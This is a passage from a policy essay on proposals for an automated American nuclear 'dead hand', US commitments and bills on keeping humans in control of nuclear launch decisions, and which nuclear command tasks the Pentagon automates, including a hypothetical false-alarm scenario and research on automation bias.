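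| Decision to retaliate | President, with the closest prepared response on screen | Made in peacetime; software matches it to the attack | Leaders if in contact, otherwise officers in a bunker |
| Order | President authorises it | Software authorises it | Officers launch command rockets that broadcast it |
| Firing | Forces carry out the order | Same | Silo missiles can launch without their crews |

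The American automatic mode would remove two checks that Perimeter kept. It could respond before anything had exploded, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out about the 2019 version, and it would give the order without an officer's involvement. Lowther and McGiffin obscure this difference in their 2024 account of Perimeter by leaving out the explosion sensors and the duty officers, although ABC News included the officers in its summary. They write that a loss of contact with the leadership leads to the launch of the command rockets. A reader could conclude that the United States would only be copying Russia, but the proposed system would be more automatic than the one most witnesses describe.

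Lowther has since described a narrower trigger. In a 2025 interview with Politico, reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), he said that the system would respond automatically if it "lost contact with the president", comparing it to Perimeter. The 2024 article did not include that condition, which would leave the decision with the president as long as he could be reached and limit the system to the situation for which people usually want a dead hand. But a broken link can also cut off contact with a president, and the vice president may be alive and legally entitled to decide. As Lowther described it, the system would carry out the missing president's choice without looking for a successor, whereas Perimeter first tried to reach the General Staff.

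### Whether a choice made in advance is a decision

Lowther and McGiffin maintain that the president decides under their plan. Humans choose every response and switch on automatic mode, and the software only compares the attack with the list. In 2024 they wrote that their system "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority".

In 2019 they had described it very differently, writing that an American system would be more than a dead man's switch because "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment". The mechanism had hardly changed by 2024, since in both versions the president approves the responses and the machine selects among them. The 2024 article added the manual mode and the voting algorithms, and stopped calling the machine's part a decision.

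The later description is fair when the attack closely resembles one that the president considered. It becomes less accurate as the two diverge, because "closest" can be measured in different ways. An attack with eight missiles might be closest to one plan by number of weapons, to another by targets and to a third by the country that fired them. The engineers who choose the measure would be deciding part of the response, and the authors do not explain how they should choose it.

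A more basic objection is that a president who picks a response to an imagined attack does not know who the enemy leader will be, what the quarrel will be about or what either side will have said the day before. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, made a similar point in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), though he was not discussing Lowther and McGiffin. He said that using nuclear weapons is a political decision, in which a president weighs foreign and domestic politics and draws on personal experience. He added that if it were only analysis, the government could have fed a war plan to a computer long ago, without AI.

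In a related argument in the journal *Survival*, the political scientist Nathan Orlando grants that a dead hand offers certainty, because retaliation would go ahead even if part of the command system failed. But deterrence also depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, according to a summary of his article by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*. Choices made in advance are fast because they leave no chance to reassess.

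Lowther replies that a president choosing a response during an attack, as would happen today, is likely to make a worse decision than one choosing in advance. He told Politico that no president since Ronald Reagan has taken part in nuclear war games, and that a president who first thought seriously about these weapons with five minutes left would be badly prepared. "I can't think of a worse time to learn on the job," he said. The authors admit that many readers will find advance selection "a bridge too far" and that a president might refuse to do it. They reply that nobody has tried, and that the plan would at least involve the president long before an attack.

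The present procedure also gives the president less freedom of judgement than its defenders sometimes imply. Blair (2020) wrote in *Loose Cannons* that the American nuclear posture has a momentum of its own and pushes presidents towards "pre-programmed contingency plans". Today, a president would have minutes to choose from options that military planners wrote. Under Lowther and McGiffin's plan, the president would at least have studied the options and formed a view beforehand.

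This is a good argument for rehearsal and the manual mode, but a much weaker one for the automatic mode. A president could hold the same planning sessions, keep a record of the choices in the football and consult it during an attack. The president would then have those considered choices and the facts of the real attack, while the automatic system would have the same choices but only the facts its sensors and software could register. The automatic mode has an advantage only when nobody can choose, because the president is dead, out of reach or out of time. Lowther and McGiffin therefore need to show that those situations are likely enough to justify the risk of a mistaken launch, and their complaint about untrained presidents doesn't help them do that.

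Other writers have proposed ways to help a rushed president that leave the decision with a person. Ford (2026), a former American arms control official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that AI could let a president adjust the prepared options during the crisis, for instance by sparing some targets, and see the likely casualties. He would use AI's speed to fit the response to the actual attack, instead of retrieving one prepared in advance as Lowther and McGiffin propose. Ford does see "some logic" in full autonomy once leaders have failed to prevent an all-out nuclear war and the main task is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly.

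Winnefeld's proposal for a delayed response (Carnegie Endowment, 2019) starts from the same worry about presidents who have never rehearsed. He blames part of the danger on the belief that a president must either launch at once or do nothing.

O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft and a "Letter of Last Resort" on each missile submarine. Britain uses such letters, in which the prime minister tells submarine captains what to do if the government has been destroyed. Like a dead hand, a letter records a choice made before anyone has seen the attack, so critics who accept the letters can't object to a dead hand just because the choice is made in advance. They can object that a dead hand lacks a captain, who opens the letter after the attack and can notice if the instructions make no sense.

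### Reception in Washington

The proposal has never been American policy, and as of late 2026 no serving official appears to have endorsed it in public. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, republished the 2019 article on its website, but that shows only that the service thought it worth reading. By 2024 both authors were vice presidents of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies. In 2025 a senior Trump administration official told Politico that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons, and the magazine found that only a minority of experts were discussing a dead hand. In 2026, according to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department was not considering any policy that would let AI make the launch decision.

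The idea is now cited mainly as the standard example of the case for automation. Schwartz and Horowitz still cited Lowther and McGiffin for it in August 2026, in an article that advised NATO countries against automating nuclear launches. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives a political reason why leaders have not taken up the idea, arguing that proposing to hand nuclear decisions to AI would end any elected leader's career. The essay notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". That figure measures trust in AI generally. No president has yet asked voters about a plan in which the president had chosen every response, and they might react differently to it.

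## What the United States has said and what binds it

American officials have mostly rejected a dead hand without using the name. They promise that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, and leave listeners to infer that no machine will retaliate by itself. But officials have worded this promise in several ways, and Lowther and McGiffin's plan would violate some versions but arguably comply with others.

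In August 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, came close to directly ruling out an automated launch system. He told reporters that visitors to his headquarters would "not see a WOPR there", referring to the computer that controls American nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames* (The Washington Times, 2024). The article also describes Russia's Dead Hand, but the newspaper made that comparison, not Cotton. In November he added that Strategic Command would never have such a machine, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *STRATCOM Boss*.

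A WOPR takes the launch decision away from people who are alive and able to make it, whereas a dead hand is supposed to act only when they are gone. Someone could therefore find a WOPR absurd and still want a dead hand, as Lowther seemed to in 2025 when he described a system that would respond after losing contact with the president.

The Trump administration has said less. The senior official who answered Politico's questions in 2025 said only that the administration "supports the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons". The Pentagon did not reply when the magazine asked whether new guidance on nuclear decisions was coming, according to the article reprinted by Kritik Bakis. "Human control" could mean that a person approves each step of a launch, or only that a president switched the system on.

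### The sentence of 2022

The United States made its strictest public promise under the Biden administration. In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, an account of American nuclear strategy, the Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

This sentence covers most of the six steps of a launch, from assessing the warning to firing, and assumes that the president decides in between. It doesn't mention AI, so it applies to a fixed rule like Perimeter's as much as to a trained model.

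The word "critical" leaves the department some room to interpret its promise. Satellites already detect missile launches without human help, so the promise can't mean that a person takes part in everything that informs the president. It was presumably written with something like the present warning teams in mind. The review does not list the critical actions or explain what the human in the loop has to do. An officer who clicks "confirm" on whatever the software reports is in the loop, as is one who spends three minutes comparing satellite and radar data.

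The sentence also does not address the situation dead hands are designed for, in which no president is left to inform. The natural reading is that nobody launches until a lawful successor decides. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that under their plan the president did decide, perhaps years earlier. But in their automatic mode, the software would still assess the attack, pick a response and authorise it with nobody involved. It is hard to see those actions as anything but critical, so the automatic mode would break the 2022 promise even if one accepts that a decision made years earlier counts.

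### Promising only that AI will not decide

Officials often promise less than this. "We must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us," Cotton told an intelligence conference in October 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. The Pentagon spokesperson whom Vaddi cited in 2026 likewise ruled out only a policy that would let AI make the launch decision.

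That promise covers one of six steps. A government could keep it while software assessed the warning, chose the response and drafted the order, leaving the president a few minutes to approve a result nobody had checked. This arrangement would break the 2022 promise, at least if no human took part in the assessment.

In the same speech, Cotton asked for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", which suggests he was worried about AI influencing decisions that people formally make. He also said that AI would "enhance" decision-making, and some people took this to mean he wanted a machine to order nuclear strikes. A month later he complained that they had misinterpreted him.

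The narrow promise that AI will never decide to use nuclear weapons does not settle the argument with Lowther and McGiffin either, because they say their plan already keeps it. A future administration could build their automatic mode and still plausibly make the same promise.

At least one official put the position more broadly. Tarun Chhabra, who directed technology policy at the National Security Council, said in June 2024 that China had declined to match the American commitment. The Washington Times paraphrased him as saying that autonomous systems should not be "near" any decision to launch. Taken literally, that might exclude some of the analysis and advice that Cotton wanted from AI, but the wording was probably loose, and "near" may be the reporter's word.

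The Pentagon's other statements in 2026 were about AI in weapons generally. In March a report carried by Newswav, *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill to limit*, quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". In June a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

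The June statement answered questions from Bloomberg, whose story NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Bloomberg had found that the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at, describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It forecasts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

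The passages Bloomberg quoted describe a possible future and do not mention nuclear weapons, so they don't contradict what the official said about the present. But they show that military planners regard keeping a human in the loop as a description of how weapons work now, which may change, whereas the 2022 review treats it as a commitment for nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think that much work remains on the American commitment to human control. A reasonable first step would be to specify which actions are critical and what the human has to do in each.

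### The reasons officials give

Officials seldom explain at length why a human must decide, and much of the fuller argument comes from people outside government.

The Department of Defense put the 2022 promise at the end of a paragraph about nuclear war starting by accident or through an unauthorised launch. The same paragraph mentions layers of control over the missiles and procedures to prevent a "misinformed" launch. The human therefore appears as one more safeguard against error. Cotton raised a slightly different worry in August 2024, when he said that nobody would want a WOPR to make such decisions because people would not understand what its decision would do in a conflict. A machine could correctly detect an attack and still choose a response that made the war much worse.

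In the same paragraph, the department answered the argument from attack-time compression, though without using that term. It expressed high confidence that its sensors would detect and identify an attack, and said that "in the most plausible scenarios that concern policy leaders today" the president would have time for full deliberation. It also said that the United States can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can withstand a first strike.

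This is a good reply to the claim that a president with six minutes must either fire or lose the ability to retaliate, but it does much less to answer the fear of a decapitation strike. A surprise strike on Washington may well not be among the "most plausible scenarios", but Lowther and McGiffin would say that deterrence has to work in the implausible ones too.

The official texts more often assume presidential authority than argue for it. The closest to an argument is a memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster "while safeguarding the constitutional chain of command", and it defines a chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". Software is not an individual, so a system that authorised a launch by itself would break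 the chain under this definition, though the memorandum does not draw that conclusion. The chain-of-command wording may have been aimed more at AI companies, since another passage tells agencies to make sure that no company can switch off a system the military depends on.

Accountability gets even less attention in connection with nuclear weapons. The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but the obligations it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Members of Congress have been more direct. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill on military AI in March 2026. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide" and should stay with humans "regardless of the merits" of using AI.

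That last phrase matters because the other reasons, that software makes mistakes or behaves unpredictably, get weaker as the software improves. Slotkin's objection would still apply to a system that outperformed any president, though her office mostly asserts it rather than defending it.

Two former officials have given their own reasons, which are not government policy. Vaddi, now at Sandia National Laboratories, argued that using nuclear weapons is a political decision, and told ChinaTalk that he was speaking for himself. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in 2025 that speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement in them would probably do more harm than good to stability between nuclear powers. He acknowledged that many experts also see stabilising effects in some settings, in a passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but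 Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*.

### The prohibition that Trump rescinded

In October 2024 Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, together with a framework of rules for how agencies could use AI in national security. The framework prohibited certain uses outright, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. In nearly the same words as the 2022 posture review, it prohibited agencies from removing the human from the actions the review had covered. This prohibition, which lasted about a year and a half, was firmer than the review's statement of what the government would do.

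Trump's June 2026 memorandum "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was issued with Biden's memorandum and under its authority, so the new memorandum almost certainly rescinded it too. The public text of the new memorandum contains nothing about nuclear weapons.

The nuclear clause most likely disappeared because it was part of a package that the administration disliked for other reasons. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House complained that Biden's memorandum was outdated, burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. None of these complaints concerns nuclear command, and the clause's removal does not mean that the administration wants to automate nuclear launches.

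The administration may have restored the rule somewhere else. The memorandum ordered several follow-up documents within 90 days, by early September 2026. One is a classified annex on sensitive issues, which could easily include a rule about nuclear weapons. Another is an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The current version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon has never clearly defined the phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A classified rule could still bind the officers who have to follow it, but it would do little to reassure anyone else, because nobody outside the government could read it.

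Trump's order does not mention the 2022 review, which predates Biden's memorandum by two years. But a posture review only describes an administration's own strategy, and the next administration can write a different one without asking Congress. The 2022 review itself dropped "hedging against an uncertain future" from the stated purposes of nuclear weapons and cancelled a planned nuclear cruise missile for the navy. It is unclear whether the Trump administration regards the human-in-the-loop sentence as its own policy. The official's 2025 remark about human control is consistent with that sentence but commits the government to much less.

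A president can also follow a secret policy. The Furtherance orders of the Cold War, which delegated launch authority, were not public while in force. A dead hand would be harder to introduce in secret. Delegating authority to a general takes a signed order, whereas an automatic system would need new software and connections across the NC3 system, which Congress would have to fund.

### What Congress has done

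Congress could turn the promise into a law that a president cannot cancel alone. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four, made the first serious attempt in April 2023. Their bill would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for one, unless the system was under meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

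Congress instead passed a milder provision on AI in December 2024, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* opens with opportunities, such as using AI to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. It then states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it lists among those safeguards "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

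Congress wrote "should", and the section contains no prohibition, spending limit, penalty or duty to report. An official who ignored it would depart from declared national policy but would not break any specific rule in it. The wording therefore does not support the description in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, which says it ensures that final authorisation stays under human control.

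It is also narrower than the 2022 sentence. The clause requires human action "in execution" of the president's decisions, but it does not require a human to assess the warning or make the decision at the time. Suppose software matched an attack to one of the president's peacetime choices and sent out an order, and missile crews then turned their keys. An administration could argue that it had respected the principle because the crews took positive human action to execute a presidential decision. A critic could object that the clause's safeguards also include "validation of communications from command authorities", and that an order written by software does not come from any such authority. The section's wording is too loose to determine who would be right.

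Senator Elissa Slotkin evidently did not think it settled much. "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," she said of military AI in general at a Senate hearing in early 2026. Her bill would ban the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. It would also stop the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation and from using AI to spy on Americans, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). The Pentagon insisted it already complied with the bill's limits. If so, a ban would not change what it does today, but a later administration would have to go back to Congress to reverse the policy.

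Several similar bills followed in the next three months. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) went furthest on nuclear weapons of those the Arms Control Association describes, because it would also ban using AI for nuclear targeting. The version that made progress came from Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats on defence. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of their text into its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June.

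The draft generally favors military AI and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. It would allow autonomous systems to apply lethal force with non-nuclear weapons as long as they incorporated appropriate human judgment. It is stricter about nuclear weapons, and would ban using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The Arms Control Association calls this ban categorical, and Bloomberg Law, in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), concluded that the draft "essentially bans" launches by AI.

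The ban covers autonomous technology as well as AI, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by using fixed rules instead of a trained model. But the committee left out Gillibrand's ban on targeting. A president might therefore decide to retaliate and let software choose the targets, although that choice can determine whether a war stays limited. The draft also does not cover the assessment of warnings, which the 2022 promise does.

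Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode makes a useful test of these texts, since it is the most detailed American proposal for a dead hand.

| Text | Where it requires a human | Would it rule out the automatic mode? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or carry out the president's decision | Yes | Policy that any administration can replace |
| Markey and Lieu's bill, 2023 | Launching, and selecting or engaging targets | Very probably | Lapsed in January 2025 |
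| Cotton's remarks, 2024 | The decision | Only if matching an attack to a plan counts as deciding | None in law |
| White House framework, 2024 | Same as the 2022 review | Yes | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | Arguably not, if crews still turn the keys | Law, but it bans nothing |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Probably, though its authors would say the president had decided | Would be a binding ban if enacted |

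The draft's weak point is again the word "decision". A court or a Pentagon lawyer would probably find that software makes a decision when it determines whether the conditions for a launch have been met. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a person to approve each launch after the attack has begun.

The bill has since stalled for reasons unrelated to the nuclear ban. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the Senate failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats voted against it, and their leader cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers'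 bills and still had to use the committee's draft for the Senate side. The nuclear ban would have to survive a full Senate vote and then negotiations with the House before it reached Trump for his signature.

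## Which nuclear tasks the United States automates, and whether the line holds

The Senate committee's draft would keep AI out of the decision to launch but allow its use in nearly everything around that decision. American officials want AI used there and defend targeted automation, which gives a machine a bounded task in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), such as sorting sensor data, while people decide whether to launch.

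Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this already exists. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command. General accounts also conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop where 30 specialists broadly agreed that AI was already part of the system, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Seven months after the workshop, Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control, and communications.

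The two sides may mean different things by AI. According to the workshop report, the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, to combine early-warning data, and is probably exploring machine learning. Such rules have been in use for decades. In a 2026 study published by the same federation, Hays recounts that the first missile-warning radars already relied on automatic filtering, and that by the 1970s satellites could detect a missile's exhaust plume automatically. If Shanahan was thinking of modern trained models, both accounts could be right.

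### Six tasks

| Task | Status | What the machine produces | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting warning data | Rule-based software in use, machine learning in development | Missile tracks and alerts | Warning teams, within minutes |
| Routing messages | Discussed | A path through the network | Perhaps nobody before the message goes |
| Cyber defence | Work under way | Warnings of intrusion, possibly automatic repairs | Network staff, probably afterwards |
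| Maintenance | In use elsewhere in the military, suggested for NC3 | Forecasts of which parts will fail | Technicians, over days or weeks |
| Planning | Data analysis in use at Strategic Command, role in war plans unclear | Flight paths, possible targets, draft plans | Planners, over weeks or months |
| Presenting options | In development in 2024 | A short list of responses | Commanders and the president, within minutes |

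The United States automated the handling of warning data before any other nuclear task, and the Pentagon is now asking for more automation there. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not.

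In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, began a more ambitious project by asking companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), it would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and show results within five seconds, preferably two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A human on the loop watches and can step in, but the machine does not wait for them. The Pentagon therefore wants a product that can work with or without a human check. The request covers missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear command, though nuclear warning teams could clearly use such a tool.

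Using AI to route nuclear messages is still mostly an aspiration. Major General Ty Neuman, then head of plans at the command that runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, described the idea at a 2025 symposium covered in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He said that in a war, an enemy would have compromised some communication paths and a human operator could not tell which ones. AI would find the fastest and safest path from the president to the crews.

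At present the war room avoids this problem by sending a launch order over several kinds of link at once. Software that added paths would make the system more reliable, but software that chose one path and dropped the rest would create a new way for an order to get lost. A mistake by such software would be more likely to block a genuine order than to create a false one. Hays also warns that if software rearranged the links during an attack and accidentally cut off a key decision-maker, launch authority would in practice pass to whoever was still connected, without anyone having decided to delegate it.

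When Paul Scharre and Michael Depp spoke to War on the Rocks in 2026, cyber defence was the only nuclear use of AI they named as making progress. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been developing software that defends networks on its own. The software is appealing because it could detect an intrusion and restore a link faster than any human, but at that speed nobody could approve each action first.

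Almost nobody worries about automating maintenance. A Space Force colonel at Neuman's symposium suggested using past data to predict faults in NC3 equipment and plan upgrades. A technician can inspect a part before replacing it, and a wrong forecast usually costs money or causes an outage.

A planner who uses software to find the best flight path for a cruise missile can spend weeks checking the result, but there is much less time to check options that software helps prepare during a crisis. General Cotton wanted help in a crisis too. In November 2024 he said that if a president asked for something new, he would like to come back with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of a couple of hours. A month earlier he had said that the military was already developing tools to support leaders in complex situations where time was short.

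His successor at Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, went further in describing present use, saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's deterrence mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, a critic of these plans, quoted the statement in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes job advertisements from two contractors. General Dynamics sought an AI engineer to simplify command and control at Strategic Command, and Lockheed Martin sought a researcher to bring AI into the deterrence mission. The advertisements show the direction of the work but not what any finished tool does.

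Scharre and Depp nevertheless think that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. This is compatible with Correll's statement, since a headquarters can use AI every day without connecting it to the launch process. The Federation of American Scientists says much of NC3 is also too old to run modern AI, and sees this as a chance to set rules before newer equipment arrives. The nuclear risk could still be high even if nuclear AI is a low priority, because intelligence analysis is one of the Pentagon's priorities for AI and a president facing a possible attack would rely on that analysis.

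### Whether the tools give people more time

Officials say these tools are fundamentally different from a dead hand because they support a human decision instead of replacing it. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, told the 2025 symposium that the president would always decide. In March 2025, after Trump had returned to office, Cotton repeated to the Senate the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop.

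The difference is real. If the president does nothing, none of the tools in the table launches a missile, but the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would launch them. A faulty dead hand could therefore start a war directly, whereas a faulty warning tool would first have to mislead a person.

Officials also expect the tools to save time, and Neuman called speed "probably the most critical thing". If software cut three minutes from the analysis and briefing in Blair's timeline, the president would have ten minutes to think instead of seven. That could be enough time to bring in an adviser who would otherwise have joined too late.

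But software can't make the missiles reach the radars' field of view any sooner, so the three extra minutes would come before the radars, the second kind of sensor, had confirmed anything. The extra time would help the president consult people more than it would help anyone verify the attack.

Specialists at the federation's workshop warned that faster analysis could shorten deliberation rather than extend it, by encouraging leaders to decide faster. Rivals will also use AI, and Correll said in August 2026 that it could speed up their targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines", according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

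There are also simpler ways than AI to gain time. Lin's example is the land-based missiles in silos, which a president might feel forced to launch on warning because an attack could destroy them on the ground. Retiring them would remove that pressure without new software. Lin does not say whether the United States should do so, and there are other arguments for keeping them. But someone who wants AI in the warning system to save three minutes should explain why it is better than a change of forces or plans that could save hours. The federation recommends making this comparison before adopting any AI tool, and found in 2025 that the government had no agreed way to do it.

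### How a person in the loop can add little

The critics' best argument accepts that the president will decide. Lin asks readers to imagine a system that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation on the president's screen, with no people involved along the way. A human is still in the loop, but the president knows only what the system has shown and so might have no reason to reject a mistaken recommendation.

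Neuman concluded that a human must be in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and if the data were corrupted, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output was right. But a human who sees only the same corrupted data can't tell either, so the human needs another source of information and time to use it.

Even people who have another source of information may not look at it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and responded to certain readings. Some also had a computer aid that told them when to respond and what to do. The gauges were always right, and the aid was right most of the time. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended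 a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

The participants were students in a simulator, and missile-warning officers have far more training and far more reason to be careful. But the correct answer was always on display for the students, while officers may have nothing equivalent to check in the first minutes of a missile warning.

Automation bias can also change a person's job without any change to the rules. Someone who has accepted a hundred correct recommendations may start to approve them without checking. The Federation of American Scientists describes this in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* as a slide from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, who only observes the machine's decisions. The workshop report adds that people may lose the skill to do the work themselves, and then panic if the machine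 fails.

Officials can fairly reply that no president has ever examined raw satellite data, and that every president since the 1960s has depended on computers and on the officers who read them. This dependence isn't new, and a good trained model might mislead people less often than the older software does. A president also has information that warning systems lack, such as what the other leader said that morning. But a trained model could change the role of the warning officers, because if nobody can explain its output, they can pass it on or distrust it but can't really check it.

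Shanahan worries most that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are seeing. He thinks a ban on automated launches is relatively easy to write, and that the harder problem is AI in systems that nobody classifies as nuclear, such as intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and the networks that connect them. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about Russian troop movements, and a nuclear planner might rely on a wider assessment that includes the summary without knowing where it came from. A small error could grow as one system's output became the next one's input. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to map how AI could influence a decision.

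Some of these tools already make predictions about war. Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 with a product called Ambient, and about 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate, according to The New Republic. Such a source could be useful to an analyst if everyone who read the result knew that about 22% of the predictions were inaccurate.

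### One warning, from sensor to president

A hypothetical false alarm shows where the danger lies. During a crisis, a gas pipeline explodes near a Russian missile field, and the Pentagon has already installed tools like those it is now seeking. The times in this example follow Blair's timeline.

1. In the first minute a satellite detects the heat, and filtering software wrongly classifies it as a missile launch. People can still catch this mistake. They would find the opposite mistake much harder to catch, because if the software discarded a real launch, they might see nothing until the radars detected the missiles.
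2. Within seconds another program combines the track with intelligence reports. One report, which a language model has summarised, suggests that Russian crews are preparing to fire. The program announces an attack with 96% confidence. The report was a guess about intentions, but it has raised the score as if it were a second sensor.
3. By minute 4 the warning officers must state no, medium or high confidence. They can ask for the original satellite data, but they have about three minutes to find a reason to overrule the number on the screen.
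4. At minute 9 the head of Strategic Command starts to brief the president. Software has ranked the options by how many American missiles each would save from destruction, so waiting comes last.
5. Between minutes 10 and 15 the radars should detect incoming missiles, and there are none. If this news reaches the president clearly, it should end the alarm.

The false score at the second step does the most damage because everyone afterwards starts from it. It could decide the outcome if the president felt obliged to fire before the radars had reported, or if the software weakened the radar check. Hays expects future programs to combine sensors automatically and direct where each one looks. If a program used the satellite track to decide which faint radar echoes were missiles, the radar could appear to confirm a false track, because the two kinds of sensor would no longer be independent.

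Lin thinks AI would have failed in a similar way during the false alarm of 1979, when a training tape fed a realistic simulated attack into the warning computers. Software that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because the tape imitated exactly that data, and somebody had to check other information to find the error.

A person could prevent a launch at any of the last three steps. The president has the best chance, since current policy allows waiting until after the explosions. A president prepared to wait could avoid starting a war despite every error in this example, but one who felt bound to fire on warning might start one. How much protection human control adds therefore depends on the war plan as well as the software.

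### Tests for acceptable automation

Lin proposes six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky:

- mistakes have minor consequences
- companies already use something similar
- people have time to review the output
- people can compare the output with a known truth
- the rest of the system can work without the AI
- people can detect and limit the worst failures by means that do not depend on the AI

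Predictive maintenance meets nearly all of these conditions, while software that ranks a president's options during an attack meets very few. Nobody would have long to review the ranking, and it can't be checked against a known correct answer, because nobody can say how an enemy would have reacted to the options the president rejected. Commanders could at least keep the existing book of strike options, so that the president could still act if the software failed.

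Warning software falls in between. Engineers can test it on records of real missile launches, but they have no records of a large nuclear attack to test it on. People have only a few minutes to review its output. It can fail safely if officers receive the satellite and radar data separately and regularly practise working from them without the AI.

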